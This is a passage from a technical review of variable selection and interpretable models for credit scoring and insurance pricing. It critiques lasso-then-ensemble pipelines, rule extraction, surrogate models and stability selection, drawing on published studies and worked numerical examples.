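| $x_5$ | 2.08 | 1.76 |

With 50 variables and 1,000 rows, the lasso kept exactly four real variables in all ten runs, and CatBoost then had an RMSE of 2.18. That error is too low for the missing variable to be $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_4$, but it fits $x_3$ and $x_5$ about equally well. The lasso is unlikely to have dropped $x_5$, which has a correlation of about 0.29 with the outcome, when a useless variable typically reaches only about 0.035 by chance in 800 training rows. The missing variable is therefore probably $x_3$, though this is an inference from the formula and the reported averages.

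The lasso seems to select $x_3$ more often than chance would suggest, although ten runs are few. A recovery of 0.88 means that it found all five real variables in about four of the ten runs. If the lasso cannot distinguish $x_3$ from noise, it should select $x_3$ about as often as it selects a noise variable, which is roughly 4% of the time with 100 candidates.

In the settings with only five variables, all five matter, so there is nothing to remove. Yet most CatBoost hybrids had lower errors there than CatBoost alone. Galvão and Moral report a similar pattern in their insurance paper and take it as a sign that selection is especially helpful when there are few informative variables. A simpler explanation is that the simulation code limits an ensemble used alone to four of the five variables, while the hybrids sometimes kept all five. CatBoost's RMSE was 2.01 under this limit and 1.34 with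 ten variables, when it could keep all five that matter. The difference in squared error is 2.24, very close to the calculated increase from losing $x_3$ or $x_5$.

A scorecard builder would probably have kept $x_3$. Banding a variable and replacing each band with its weight of evidence turns a U shape into a straight line, because both ends get similar values. Many effects in credit data also run in one direction. For example, an extra missed payment rarely lowers the risk. If the variables are independent, an effect that only rises or only falls always produces some linear correlation that the lasso can detect. The lasso is therefore likely to do better on a well-prepared credit table than on Friedman's function.

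It can still miss interactions. In the earlier example, either of two factors alone raises the default rate to 20%, but both together leave it at 5%. Neither factor is linearly correlated with default, and banding them one at a time would not reveal the pattern.

### Travel insurance customers

The travel-insurance study covers 2,697 customers, some of whom had bought a policy in the previous 24 months. Galvão and Moral expanded the original columns, such as age, income and chronic illnesses, to 35 variables by adding ratios, bands and composite scores. The three penalised regressions had AUCs of 0.807 to 0.809. The AUCs of the 15 hybrids ranged from 0.848 to 0.861, and CatBoost after the lasso had the highest. The five ensembles alone ranged from 0.887 to 0.902.

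LightGBM had the highest AUC, 0.902, and used 13 variables. XGBoost reached 0.898 with only 8. Taken at face value, these results mean that a firm wanting a short list and high accuracy should use XGBoost's own variable selection. The hybrid lost 4.1 points of accuracy, which Galvão and Moral describe as slight, but this is more than the 2.6-point gap between a linear model and LightGBM on Give Me Some Credit.

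One reason to doubt the results is that two of the 35 variables are averages of the outcome. The first is the share of buyers in the customer's cluster, and the second is a moving average of purchases by age group, which had one of the largest positive coefficients in all three regressions. The researchers built these variables before they split the data, so the test customers' own purchases went into them. If a moving average covers five customers, a buyer's own purchase raises her value by 20 percentage points, which partly reveals the outcome to the model. The leak would be small if the window were very wide. Calculating the averages from the training rows only would prevent it.

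The hybrids also seem to have been tested differently from the ensembles alone. Recall is the share of one class that a model identifies correctly. All five recall figures for the ensembles alone match a whole number divided by 255, the size of one class in the 539-row test set. XGBoost's 0.9529, for instance, is 243/255. The hybrids' figures don't match any such fraction, which suggests they are averages over several rounds of cross-validation.

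The study's stated rule was to keep every variable with a non-zero coefficient, so ridge should have passed all 35 variables to CatBoost. CatBoost after ridge would then have had the same information as CatBoost alone, yet its AUC was 0.860 instead of 0.899. Unless the ridge list was shorter, a difference in tuning or testing must explain most of that gap, and could explain much of the lasso's gap too. Chance is a less likely explanation, because an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.014 on a test set of this size.

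The F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of positive predictions that are correct, are even less comparable. Unlike AUC, F1 changes when the positive and negative classes are swapped, and the linear models' scores are calculated with the larger class of 284 customers as positive, while the scores for the ensembles alone are calculated with the smaller class of 255 as positive.

Some customers may also appear in the data twice. The notebook *Travel Insurance Prediction* analyses a public data set with the same column names but only 1,987 rows, 710 fewer than in the study. The study's larger class has about 1,420 members, scaled up from the test set, which is twice 710. Copying every buyer once to balance the classes would produce these numbers. A random split would then put a copy of about four in five test buyers into the training data. An ensemble can memorise individual rows more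 easily than a linear model can, so copies would exaggerate LightGBM's 9-point lead over the regressions. This is a guess from the row counts, but it would be easy to check by searching the file for duplicates.

The study is therefore weak evidence about the size of any gap, and it doesn't show that the lasso step improves an ensemble. Repeating it with one test procedure and clean variables would be more informative than interpreting differences in the third decimal place.

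### What a shorter list makes readable

Galvão and Moral argue that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. A hybrid has fewer inputs, so it runs faster and is easier to document, which matters because insurers need extensive documentation and expert review before they launch a product. They also prefer a selector that is independent of the final model, because an ensemble that ranks its own inputs can favour variables that suit its way of splitting. This concern is reasonable, since importance scores can be arbitrary. Another advantage of the lasso is that a validator can rerun it with the same penalty on the same data and get the same list of variables.

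With fewer inputs, the firm has fewer data feeds to buy and monitor, and a validator can examine every pair of variables, since 8 variables form only 28 pairs. But an ensemble that selects its own variables brings the same benefits. Speed depends mainly on the number and depth of the trees. The best hybrid has 389 trees of depth four, with up to 6,224 leaves, while XGBoost alone has 239 trees of depth three, with up to 1,912 leaves.

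The final model is still an ensemble, so the pipeline shows which variables can matter but not how the model uses them. The coefficients from the selection step describe a different model from the one that makes the predictions, so they can mislead, although Galvão and Moral present them as a source of interpretability. For example, a linear model of Friedman's function gives $x_1$ a coefficient of about +6.7, but when $x_2$ is 1, raising $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the outcome by 10. A firm that used the linear coefficient to explain an accurate ensemble's prediction in that range would get the direction wrong, and a refusal notice written this way would fail the test of faithfulness.

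The coefficients in the insurance study are hard to interpret even as a description of the linear models. The number of chronic illnesses divided by age has the largest coefficient under ridge, −33.4, but its coefficient is −9.9 under the elastic net and is not among the lasso's ten largest. If the ridge coefficient applies to the raw ratio, its size is mostly due to the units. A 30-year-old with one chronic illness has a ratio of 0.033, which lowers the log-odds of a purchase by only 1.1. Several of the other variables are composite scores with hand-picked weights, and a customer would learn very little from being told that her "InsuranceScore" was low.

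A lender that uses the pipeline therefore still needs Shapley values or a similar method to explain each refusal. The calculation is simpler with 8 variables than with 300, and the attribution is less likely to be split between near-duplicates. Any method that produces a short list of variables would bring the same advantages. The lender could also fit an explainable boosting machine to the selected variables, which would make the final model itself readable.

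### Selectors that allow for curves

The most direct fix is to select variables with a method that can detect curved relationships. On Friedman's function, CatBoost's importance ranking identified the real variables almost perfectly once there were at least 200 rows. With 50 rows and 100 variables, it found only half of them, while the lasso found 74%. A linear selector may therefore be better for very small samples, although the lasso's selection lowered CatBoost's error only from 3.40 to 3.35 in that case.

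A lender that prefers to keep the lasso can give it extra columns. Adding $(x_3-0.5)^2$ would solve the problem completely, since the outcome depends linearly on that column. Plain $x_3^2$ would work less well because its correlation with $x_3$ is 0.97, so the lasso would need two large coefficients of opposite sign, which its penalty discourages. With weight-of-evidence bands, the lender doesn't have to guess the shape of the relationship. Like the averages in the insurance study, the bands use the outcome, so the lender must calculate them from the training rows alone.

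Melikechi (2026), in *Prior-data fitted networks for variable selection*, takes a newer approach. He trained a neural network, CD-PFN, on about 12 million simulated data sets in which he knew which variables were relevant. Given a new table, the network estimates for each variable the probability that the outcome depends on it once all the others are known. In one test he drew 100 patients and 50 genes at random from cancer data and generated an outcome from five of the genes, repeating this 50 times. He scored each method by how well it ranked the five real genes above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score:

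| Method | Straight-line effects | Curved effects of a familiar kind | Curved effects of an unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bayesian selector | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| CD-PFN | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| DART (Bayesian trees) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The linear selector's score falls from 0.95 to 0.35, which suggests that the trouble with $x_3$ is not limited to Friedman's function. CD-PFN's score drops almost not at all when the curves resemble those in its training data, but it drops much more when they don't, and a lender cannot know beforehand which case applies. DART's low scores show that using trees does not guarantee good selection, at least with 100 rows.

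A lender can also use the network's probabilities to decide how many variables to keep, by keeping as many as possible while their average probability of irrelevance stays below a chosen limit. If the four leading variables have probabilities of relevance of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.70, the average probability of irrelevance is 4.7% for the first three and 11% for all four. With a limit of 10%, the lender would keep three. The guarantee is only approximate, since the probabilities are estimates.

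CD-PFN has two drawbacks for a bank. Melikechi trained it on tables of at most 1,024 rows and 512 variables, far smaller than most loan books. It is also opaque, so a validator who asked why a variable was missing from the model would get a probability but no explanation. The validator could at least add the variable back and check whether the predictions improved.

Some newer selectors address a different weakness, the selection of noise variables. *Nonlinear Boosting with Multiple Testing in High-Dimensional Generalised Linear Models* (2026) describes a method for yes-or-no outcomes that adds one variable at a time, always the most significant given those already in the model. It adjusts for the number of candidates tested, which makes a noise variable less likely to enter by chance. Under its assumptions, the method eventually finds all the real variables and no others. Despite the word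 "nonlinear" in the title, those assumptions include a generalised linear model, the family that includes logistic regression. A variable with a U-shaped effect would therefore still have a coefficient of zero unless the analyst transformed it first. The method could shorten the lasso's list of eight variables, but it would not bring back $x_3$.

A lender can check whether any selector has dropped important variables by fitting the same ensemble with and without the selection step and comparing the errors on the same test rows. In the simulation with 50 variables, CatBoost's error was 2.18 after the lasso and 1.35 without it, which would have shown that something important was missing.

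## Extracting a small readable model from a tree ensemble

A lender that selects variables with the lasso before fitting an ensemble may throw away a useful one. It can avoid this by first fitting the ensemble to all the variables, using it to find out which variables, thresholds and interactions matter, and then building a small readable model to score customers instead of the ensemble. The lender can extract a list of variables, single rules, whole trees or the shape of each variable's effect from the ensemble.

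### Choosing variables by Shapley value

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, took only a list of variables. They used loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, of which about 20% had defaulted. They wanted a model that would suit the rules on bank capital, where the European Banking Authority advises against using too many variables or needlessly complex methods. Their procedure has four steps:

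1. Fit XGBoost to all 87 columns.
2. Rank the columns by their Shapley values.
3. Fit a readable model to the top 10 or 20 columns. They tried an EBM and penalised logistic tree regression, a method described below.
4. Remove near-duplicates, check the interactions, consult experts and refit.

| Model | AUC, all 87 columns | AUC, top 20 | AUC, top 20 without near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6653 | | |
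| XGBoost | 0.6687 | 0.6641 | 0.6658 |
| EBM | 0.6744 | 0.6720 | 0.6725 |

Accuracy barely rose beyond 10 columns, so they kept 10, which cut the number of columns by 88.5%. They show the 10-column results only in a graph, where the EBM does at least as well as XGBoost and penalised logistic tree regression does worse than both.

The 88.5% reduction, from 87 columns to 10, overstates how much simpler the model became. Schwartz and colleagues had given every home state, loan purpose, housing status and length of employment its own yes-or-no column, and the states alone account for around 50 of the 87. The 10 columns that XGBoost ranked highest, including one for whether the borrower lives in New York, still come from eight of the original variables, so a lender would have to collect all eight.

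The researchers could also have found these columns without an ensemble. The EBM ranks the same 10 at the top, and logistic regression's top 10 includes 9 of them. The study is good evidence that a few variables carry nearly all the signal in these loans. But XGBoost, which the researchers had not tuned extensively, was only 0.3 points better than logistic regression, so the study is weak evidence that extraction can preserve a large gain in accuracy.

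The test was realistic because the model was trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on later ones. But Schwartz and colleagues mention no separate data for choosing the cut-off of 10, so they may have chosen it using the test results. The curve is so flat that this can't have inflated the model's measured performance much.

They also found that they could leave out the EBM's pair terms, since nine of them improved the F1 score by at most 0.4%. One pair term seemed to raise the predicted risk for people with high incomes and small loans, which they thought made no financial sense. But a pair term only corrects two curves, and both curves ran in the expected direction, so the model's total prediction for these people may have been sensible.

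### Turning splits into regression terms

RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, takes individual rules from the trees. Each path from the top of a tree gives a rule, such as "late payment and job change". The model is a regression on these rules, usually together with the original variables:

$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \sum_k \gamma_k r_k(x)$$

Here $r_k(x)$ is 1 if the applicant meets every condition in rule $k$ and 0 otherwise. An ensemble supplies hundreds or thousands of rules, and the lasso sets most of the coefficients to zero.

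In the earlier example with four groups of borrowers, the single rule "late payment and job change", with a coefficient of 1.85 and an intercept of −2.94, gives every group the right risk. The rules "late payment" and "late payment without job change" could do the same with coefficients of 1.85 and −1.85, but the lasso penalty would be twice as large. The lasso therefore keeps the single rule and shrinks its coefficient slightly. EBM training does not particularly favor this shorter version of the model.

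Models of real data need many more rules, on average more than a hundred in Krishnamoorthy's earlier comparison. In a second 2026 paper, on source-disjoint ensembles, Krishnamoorthy notes that 10 to 20 rules can apply to one person at once, sharing variables and sometimes shifting the prediction in opposite directions. Their combined effect may be hard to understand even though each rule is easy to read.

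The rules are also by-products of trees that the algorithm grew for another purpose. According to Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, picking rules from a finished forest usually gives a worse balance of accuracy and simplicity than boosting the rules directly, one at a time, and refitting all the coefficients after each addition. Their method also allows conditions on a weighted sum of variables. If the variables are logarithms, the condition $\ln(\text{debt}) - \ln(\text{income}) \ge t$ is a threshold on the debt-to-income ratio. Across 14 tasks, the resulting models were simpler than their competitors and about as accurate or better. Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of simplicity does not count the extra mental arithmetic that weighted sums require.

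Penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR) uses much smaller trees. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, developed it for lenders. As *GAM(L)A* (2022) describes the method, the first step is to fit a tree with one split for every variable and a tree with two splits for every pair. The second step puts the resulting yes-or-no columns into a penalised logistic regression. The version used on the Lending Club data also includes the original variables:

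$$z = \beta_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j + \sum_j \beta_j \nu_j + \sum_{j<k} \gamma_{jk}\,\xi_{jk}$$

The column $\nu_j$ shows whether variable $j$ is above its threshold, and $\xi_{jk}$ whether the applicant falls in a particular leaf of the tree for variables $j$ and $k$. The penalty is an adaptive lasso, which penalises a term less if a preliminary fit gave it a large coefficient. Selecting variables first makes PLTR far more manageable, because 87 variables produce 3,915 candidate terms and 10 produce only 65.

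Strictly speaking, PLTR has no ensemble to extract from, since it builds its trees systematically. This lets it capture a pattern that greedy trees miss, in which either of two yes-or-no factors alone raises the risk of default but both together do not. One column for each factor and one for the pair are enough to reproduce any default rates for the four combinations of the factors.

On four sets of real loan data, Dumitrescu and colleagues found PLTR significantly more accurate than logistic regression and competitive with a random forest. A random forest is a fairly modest benchmark, because random forests rank below EBMs in TabArena. One threshold per variable is also coarse. The income bands in the scorecard shown earlier need four thresholds, not counting the separate band for missing values. This coarseness may be why PLTR did worse than the EBM on the Lending Club loans.

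### Thinning the ensemble

Instead of taking trees apart, a lender can keep a few of them whole. ControlBurn, a software package by Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *ControlBurn*, gives each tree $t$ a weight $w_t$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_t w_t\, a_t(x_i)\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_t u_t w_t, \qquad w_t \ge 0$$

where $a_t(x_i)$ is the tree's prediction for case $i$ and $u_t$ is the number of variables it uses. This is a lasso over trees, in which a tree with three variables costs three times as much per unit of weight as a tree with one. Most weights end up at zero.

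The penalty counts variables separately for each tree, so two trees that both use income receive the same penalty as one that uses income and one that uses age. The penalty therefore shortens the overall list of variables only indirectly. The package also includes a slower method that sets the number of variables directly.

Thinning works only if the original trees are simple. ControlBurn grows one-split trees until the training error levels off, then does the same with progressively deeper trees. In an ordinary random forest of deep trees, nearly every tree uses nearly every variable, so the method would have to keep either all the variables or none.

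Liu and colleagues used ControlBurn to predict which non-critical emergency patients a hospital would admit. ControlBurn kept 10 of 112 trees and 10 of 969 variables, and seven of the trees used only one variable each. XGBoost's test AUC was 0.90 with all the variables and 0.85 when a new XGBoost model was fitted to the 10, a step they call "polishing". A polished model is opaque again, so this amounts to a lasso-then-trees pipeline with a better variable selector. They don't report the AUC of the 10 trees alone, which someone who wanted a readable model would need. In their code examples, at least, ControlBurn selects variables using only the training rows.

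The user can give each variable a cost, or group variables so that once the model uses one, the rest of its group is free. This would be especially useful to lenders, who could group columns from the same credit report because they pay for the whole report anyway.

Krishnamoorthy restricts the ensemble while building it. The algorithm first creates yes-or-no columns that combine up to two variables, and optionally some products and differences. It then grows at most 10 small trees as in boosting, except that a variable used in one tree cannot be used in later ones. Finally, it discards the values in the leaves and fits a single lasso logistic regression to all the leaves together. This refitting raised the mean AUC by 2.2 points compared with keeping the boosted values, and it leaves no leaf value that was set to correct an earlier tree.

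Krishnamoorthy tested the method on 12 mostly medical data sets and counted the conditions that a reviewer would have to read:

| Model | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint ensemble | 0.830 | 72 | 30 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 | 78 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 279 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 | 29 |

The new method scored 0.8 points lower than XGBoost and left 96% less to read. But the EBM was the most accurate and had the fewest conditions per prediction. Its total number of conditions was very large mainly because of one data set with 178 variables, and its median total was 514. A validator who has to review the whole model would prefer the new method's 72 conditions, while either model would serve a refused applicant about equally well.

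The algorithm chose all its columns and trees using only the training part of each split, so the test data did not influence those choices. The test scores are still noisy because 11 of the 12 data sets have fewer than 600 rows. Variables are not completely separated, since terms outside the trees may still share them with one another. Forbidding all sharing lowered the mean AUC by another 1.8 points.

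In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) use only one-split trees with a few permitted thresholds, which add up to a points table. Their classification models averaged 17 rules. On home equity credit data, the AUC was 0.776, compared with 0.801 for XGBoost and 0.789 for plain logistic regression. They took the thresholds from the training rows and repeated the test on 50 random splits. In TabArena, an EBM matched LightGBM on what appear to be the same data, so the lower AUC probably comes from having so few steps and no interactions, not from readability itself.

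### Building an insurance tariff from an ensemble

Insurers usually price with a generalised linear model (GLM), a formula in which each customer characteristic multiplies the expected number of claims. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, use a boosted ensemble to decide how such a formula should group its variables:

1. Fit the ensemble to the claims data.
2. For each value of a variable, give every policyholder that value, leave everything else unchanged, and average the ensemble's predictions. The result is the variable's partial dependence curve.
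3. Merge values with similar heights on this curve into groups. For ages or other ordered values, only neighbours may merge.
4. Do the same for the strongest interactions.
5. Fit the GLM to the actual claims, using the groups as its variables.

For a variable with values $q$, the third step chooses the number of groups $k$ that minimises

$$\sum_q w_q\,(z_q - \tilde z_q)^2 + \lambda \log k$$

where $z_q$ is the height of the curve, $\tilde z_q$ the average height of the group, and $w_q$ the share of policyholders with that value. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer groups. If all the values of a variable end up in one group, the variable drops out.

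They tried this on six car insurance portfolios with between 68,000 and 678,000 policyholders. For comparison, they trained two simpler models directly on the ensemble's predictions. Accuracy here means the Poisson deviance, a standard measure of error for counts, and the last column is the share of the variation in the ensemble's predictions that each model reproduced:

| Readable model | Fitted to | Average increase in error | Match with the ensemble ($R^2$) |
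|---|---|---|---|
| GLM with extracted groups | Actual claims | 0.64% | 0.90 |
| Tree of depth four | Ensemble's predictions | 1.97% | 0.78 |
| Linear model | Ensemble's predictions | 4.79% | 0.75 |

Of the three models, the GLM matched the ensemble best, even though it was the only one not trained to match it. The linear model had no groups or interactions, and the tree was too small to combine many separate effects.

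In a Norwegian portfolio with four variables, the ensemble had 793 trees and the GLM had 12 numbers, yet the GLM's error was only 0.03% higher. The GLM's formula starts at $e^{-2.40}$, or 0.091 claims a year. For a young man in the highest-risk region with an annual limit of 8,000 kilometres, it gives $e^{-2.40+0.09+0.23-0.76-0.08}$, or 0.054. A reviewer can quickly see that the formula predicts 72% more claims for women, and can remove sex as a factor, which EU rules have barred from insurance prices since 2012.

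Henckaerts and colleagues describe no separate test set. They used cross-validation to choose $\lambda$, but the groups came from an ensemble that had apparently been trained on all the claims. The comparison may favor either model, because the ensemble can also overfit its training data. To measure the lost accuracy reliably, an insurer would have to repeat all five steps on the training rows and compare both models on new policyholders.

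### Replacing an ensemble or only explaining it

A firm could instead keep the ensemble in use and present the small model as an explanation of it. Researchers call a model used this way a surrogate, and they call training one model on another's predictions distillation. In one French insurance portfolio, the linear surrogate reproduced only 30% of the variation in the ensemble's predictions, so an insurer that used it to explain prices would largely be describing a different model.

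Even a surrogate with a respectable match can be wrong about everybody. Suppose a lender's ensemble predicts the four default rates in the earlier example exactly, and the lender fits a straight-line formula to those predictions:

| Group | Ensemble | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 5% | 0% |
| Late payment only | 5% | 10% |
| Job change only | 5% | 10% |
| Both factors | 25% | 20% |

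The surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.67. According to its formula, a late payment adds 10 percentage points to anyone's risk. In the ensemble, a late payment adds 20 points for borrowers who have changed jobs and nothing for the rest, so the surrogate's figure is wrong for every borrower.

If the lender made its decisions with the linear formula, the same statement would be true, because a late payment would add 10 points to the predicted risk. The lender would need no approximate explanation. But the decisions would be worse, because the formula overstates the risk of the two middle groups, as logistic regression did.

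Deploying the extracted model thus turns errors of explanation into errors of prediction. This is usually a good trade for a regulated firm, which can measure the lost accuracy on test data before it uses the model. Errors in a surrogate's explanations are much harder to notice, because they don't affect the ensemble's predictions.

The same applies to the better surrogates. In a Belgian portfolio, the GLM reproduced 94% of the variation in the ensemble's predictions, but for an invented high-risk driver it predicted 0.386 claims a year, 36% more than the ensemble's 0.285. An insurer that priced with the ensemble and used the GLM to explain it would therefore be explaining a price it doesn't charge. Using the GLM as the tariff avoids this problem, because its factors multiply to exactly the price charged.

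### A scorecard with a boosted correction

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes a compromise that keeps part of the ensemble in use. Thin-file applicants are people with too little credit history to score in the usual way. The hybrid first computes a probability $p$ from a logistic scorecard. XGBoost, trained on the scorecard's errors, then supplies a correction $c$, which counts for more when $p$ is near 50%. The scorecard's share of the result is

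$$\rho = \frac{p}{p+|c|}$$

A prediction is "fully interpretable" if $\rho$ is at least 0.9, "partially interpretable" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "ML-driven" below 0.7. The paper tests the hybrid on the Taiwanese credit card data and on household surveys from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The surveys don't record defaults, so the East African model predicts who has a bank account, as a stand-in for who a lender would consider.

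| | Taiwan | East Africa |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, scorecard alone | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| AUC, XGBoost alone | 0.775 | 0.873 |
| AUC, hybrid | 0.776 | 0.869 |
| Fully interpretable cases | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Partially interpretable cases | 28.6% | 34.1% |
| ML-driven cases | 65.1% | 59.4% |

The hybrid keeps nearly all of XGBoost's accuracy, and the researchers did all the fitting and tuning without the test rows. But the opaque part substantially affects most predictions, and to explain those, the paper resorts to Shapley values for the correction.

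The gain was larger for thin-file people, whom the paper identifies by low education, no phone and no formal job. AUC for this group rose from 0.782 with the scorecard to 0.840 with the hybrid, although XGBoost alone reached 0.856. Only about 37 of the 1,559 thin-file people in the test set had an account, so these figures are very uncertain.

The paper also examines who falls in the opaque region. In the East African data, it contained 66% of rural people but 48% of urban ones, 68% of people with at most primary education but 36% of the rest, and 70% of Ugandans but 48% of Kenyans. Men and women were equally likely to be there. A lender that checked only its approval rates would miss these gaps, and people in the disadvantaged groups would get a simple explanation less often.

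Part of the pattern comes from the formula for $\rho$, however. A correction of 3 percentage points gives $\rho = 0.95$ when the scorecard's probability is 60%, but only 0.63 when it is 5%. Groups with few bank accounts have low probabilities, so the formula tends to put them in the opaque region even if their corrections are no larger. If the model predicted who has *no* account, the 5% would become 95% and the same correction would give $\rho = 0.97$. The paper acknowledges that the ratio favours high probabilities and changes when the outcome is reversed. A measure on the log-odds scale, which the paper suggests for future work, would give a fairer test.

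The audit's figures on predicted outcomes also need careful reading. The four-fifths rule is a common benchmark under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's. The paper's text does not count gender among the attributes that fail this rule, but the hybrid predicts account ownership for women at only 43% of the rate for men. Much of this gap may reflect real differences in who has an account, as the paper argues for education.

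A lender may not need the opaque correction. In East Africa, the correction relied mainly on phone access, age, household position and country, all of which the scorecard already used. The correction was therefore adding curves and interactions, which an EBM can also learn. On the Taiwanese data, EBMs in two other studies had AUCs of 0.783 and 0.784, against the hybrid's 0.776. The studies used different test rows, so the EBM may not be better, but its AUC was at least close, and it left no region of opaque predictions to audit.

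## What changes when there are many correlated variables

Most of the public data sets used in the comparisons so far have few variables. Give Me Some Credit has 10 and the Taiwanese credit card data has 23, while the Federal Reserve staff had 312 and a large lender may have more. Extra variables cause two problems. Some correlate with the outcome by chance, and many carry much of the same information, so different short lists of variables predict about equally well. How much each problem matters depends largely on the number of rows.

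### More columns than rows, or just many columns

Geneticists often have far more variables than rows. One table on vitamin production in bacteria has 115 samples and 4,088 genes. Ordinary regression has no unique solution for such a table, so the analyst has to assume something, such as that most genes are irrelevant. Lenders and insurers usually have more rows per variable, and the Federal Reserve's table had more than 600. Tables like that are difficult because their variables overlap. For example, columns for late payments in the past 6, 12 and 24 months record much the same thing.

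Researchers use "high-dimensional" and "big data" for both situations, and for many tables with fewer than 100 variables. *The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) surveyed the 50 most cited empirical papers that cite lasso-based methods built to cope with more variables than rows. Only one paper used data with more variables than rows, and 62% had fewer than one variable per five rows. Galvão and Moral simulated at most 100 variables, and their insurance data had at most 35. Results from tables of that size may not carry over to a lender with 300 columns.

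### How chance misleads selection

Suppose a table has $p$ variables that have nothing to do with the outcome. In a sample of $n$ rows, each will still show a small correlation with it, typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, these chance correlations behave like draws from a standard bell curve, and the largest of $p$ such draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln p}$. The largest chance correlation is therefore roughly

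$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}$$

| Rows | Useless variables | Largest chance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 115 | 4,088 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 312 | 0.03 |
| 200,437 | 312 | 0.008 |

The rule runs a little high. For the first two rows of the table, the median is closer to 0.13 and 0.24.

A group of irrelevant variables can appear to fit an outcome even better than a single one. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) approximated how well the best such group will seem to fit. With 200 rows and 1,000 candidate variables, the best five have a correlation of about 0.5 with the outcome, so they would appear to explain a quarter of its variation. Correlation among the variables offers little protection, since the results changed only modestly when 500 of the 1,000 variables had a correlation of 0.8 with one another.

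The paper also analyzes real data from 90 people, with 47,292 gene measurements each. The lasso chose 25 of these measurements to predict the activity of another gene, and the refitted model had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. This is less impressive than it looks, because a single useless measurement could reach a correlation of nearly 0.5 by chance in a table of this size.

At the Federal Reserve's scale, chance correlations are a minor worry, because almost any useful variable has a correlation well above 0.008. They can become a problem again when defaults are rare. In the earlier portfolio of 10,000 loans with 100 defaults, a variable whose average differs by 0.3 standard deviations between defaulters and everyone else has a correlation with default of only about 0.03. That is no higher than the largest correlation expected by chance among 312 useless variables.

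### Near-copies and the lasso

With plenty of rows and defaults, the main problem is that the lasso has to choose between variables that carry the same information. Statisticians had long observed that the lasso tends to keep only one of them, and Faletto and Bien (2022) proved this for a simple case in *Cluster Stability Selection*. In that case, something the lender cannot observe, such as financial strain, affects the outcome. The table contains two equally good measurements of it and a weaker variable unrelated to either. As the number of rows increases and the two measurements grow more alike, the lasso is equally likely to select either measurement first. It then selects the weaker variable, because the other measurement adds almost no new information.

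When variables are highly correlated, lasso can select different ones in two samples from the same population. More rows make the selection steadier only if one variable really is a better predictor; between equivalent variables, the choice stays random at any sample size. If two columns have a correlation of 0.98, the gap between their correlations with the outcome has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2(1-0.98)/n}$, which is 0.006 with 1,000 rows and 0.0004 with 200,000. If one column is better by 0.001, a lender with 200,000 rows will nearly always see lasso select it first, while the choice for a lender with 1,000 rows is close to random. Lasso selection is therefore probably steadier in a large loan book than in most published studies, which is a point in favour of the lasso-then-trees pipeline.

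### Stability selection

The usual remedy comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*. The analyst draws a random half of the rows, runs the lasso, notes which variables it keeps, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The final list contains the variables that the lasso kept in more than a set share $\pi$ of the half-samples. If the lasso keeps $q$ of $p$ variables on average, the expected number $V$ of useless variables on the final list satisfies

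$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 312 variables, 10 kept each time and a cut-off of 90%, the limit is 0.4.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on the bacteria data. They shuffled all but 6 of the 4,088 genes across the samples, so that only those 6 could be related to vitamin production. The ordinary lasso, with its penalty set by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all among the six unshuffled ones. A version that also randomises the lasso ranked all six above every shuffled gene.

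The bound assumes that every useless variable is equally likely to be selected, which is implausible when some are near-copies of useful ones. Stability selection can also rank near-copies too low, because selections are split among them. Faletto and Bien simulated data with 200 rows and 100 variables. Ten variables were close measurements of one strong hidden cause, ten had weak effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Any of the ten close measurements would have been the best single choice for prediction. But the lasso chose different ones on different subsamples, so stability selection ranked them below many of the weak variables and, for most list lengths, predicted worse than the plain lasso.

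If a lender had six equally good late-payment columns, the lasso would pick each one in about 17% of the half-samples. A cut-off of 60% would remove all six, even though the lasso had picked a late-payment column every time. Faletto and Bien propose counting how often the lasso picks *any* member of a group, then using a weighted average of the group as one variable. This suits a regulated lender because it already has to decide which variables belong together when it writes refusal notices, and "late payments" is a reason an applicant can understand.

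Other remedies have been tested mostly on biomedical data. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) raises the penalty on variables that rank low for predictive power after adjusting for correlation. *KGroups* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) sorts variables into groups and keeps the most informative one from each. This worked better than keeping the top-ranked variables on 14 wide biological data sets.

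### Whether a short list exists

All these methods assume that a few variables matter and the rest do not. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tested this assumption instead of making it. In their linear model, each coefficient follows the rule

$$\beta_j \sim \begin{cases} N(0,\,\sigma^2\gamma^2) & \text{with probability } q \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1-q \end{cases}$$

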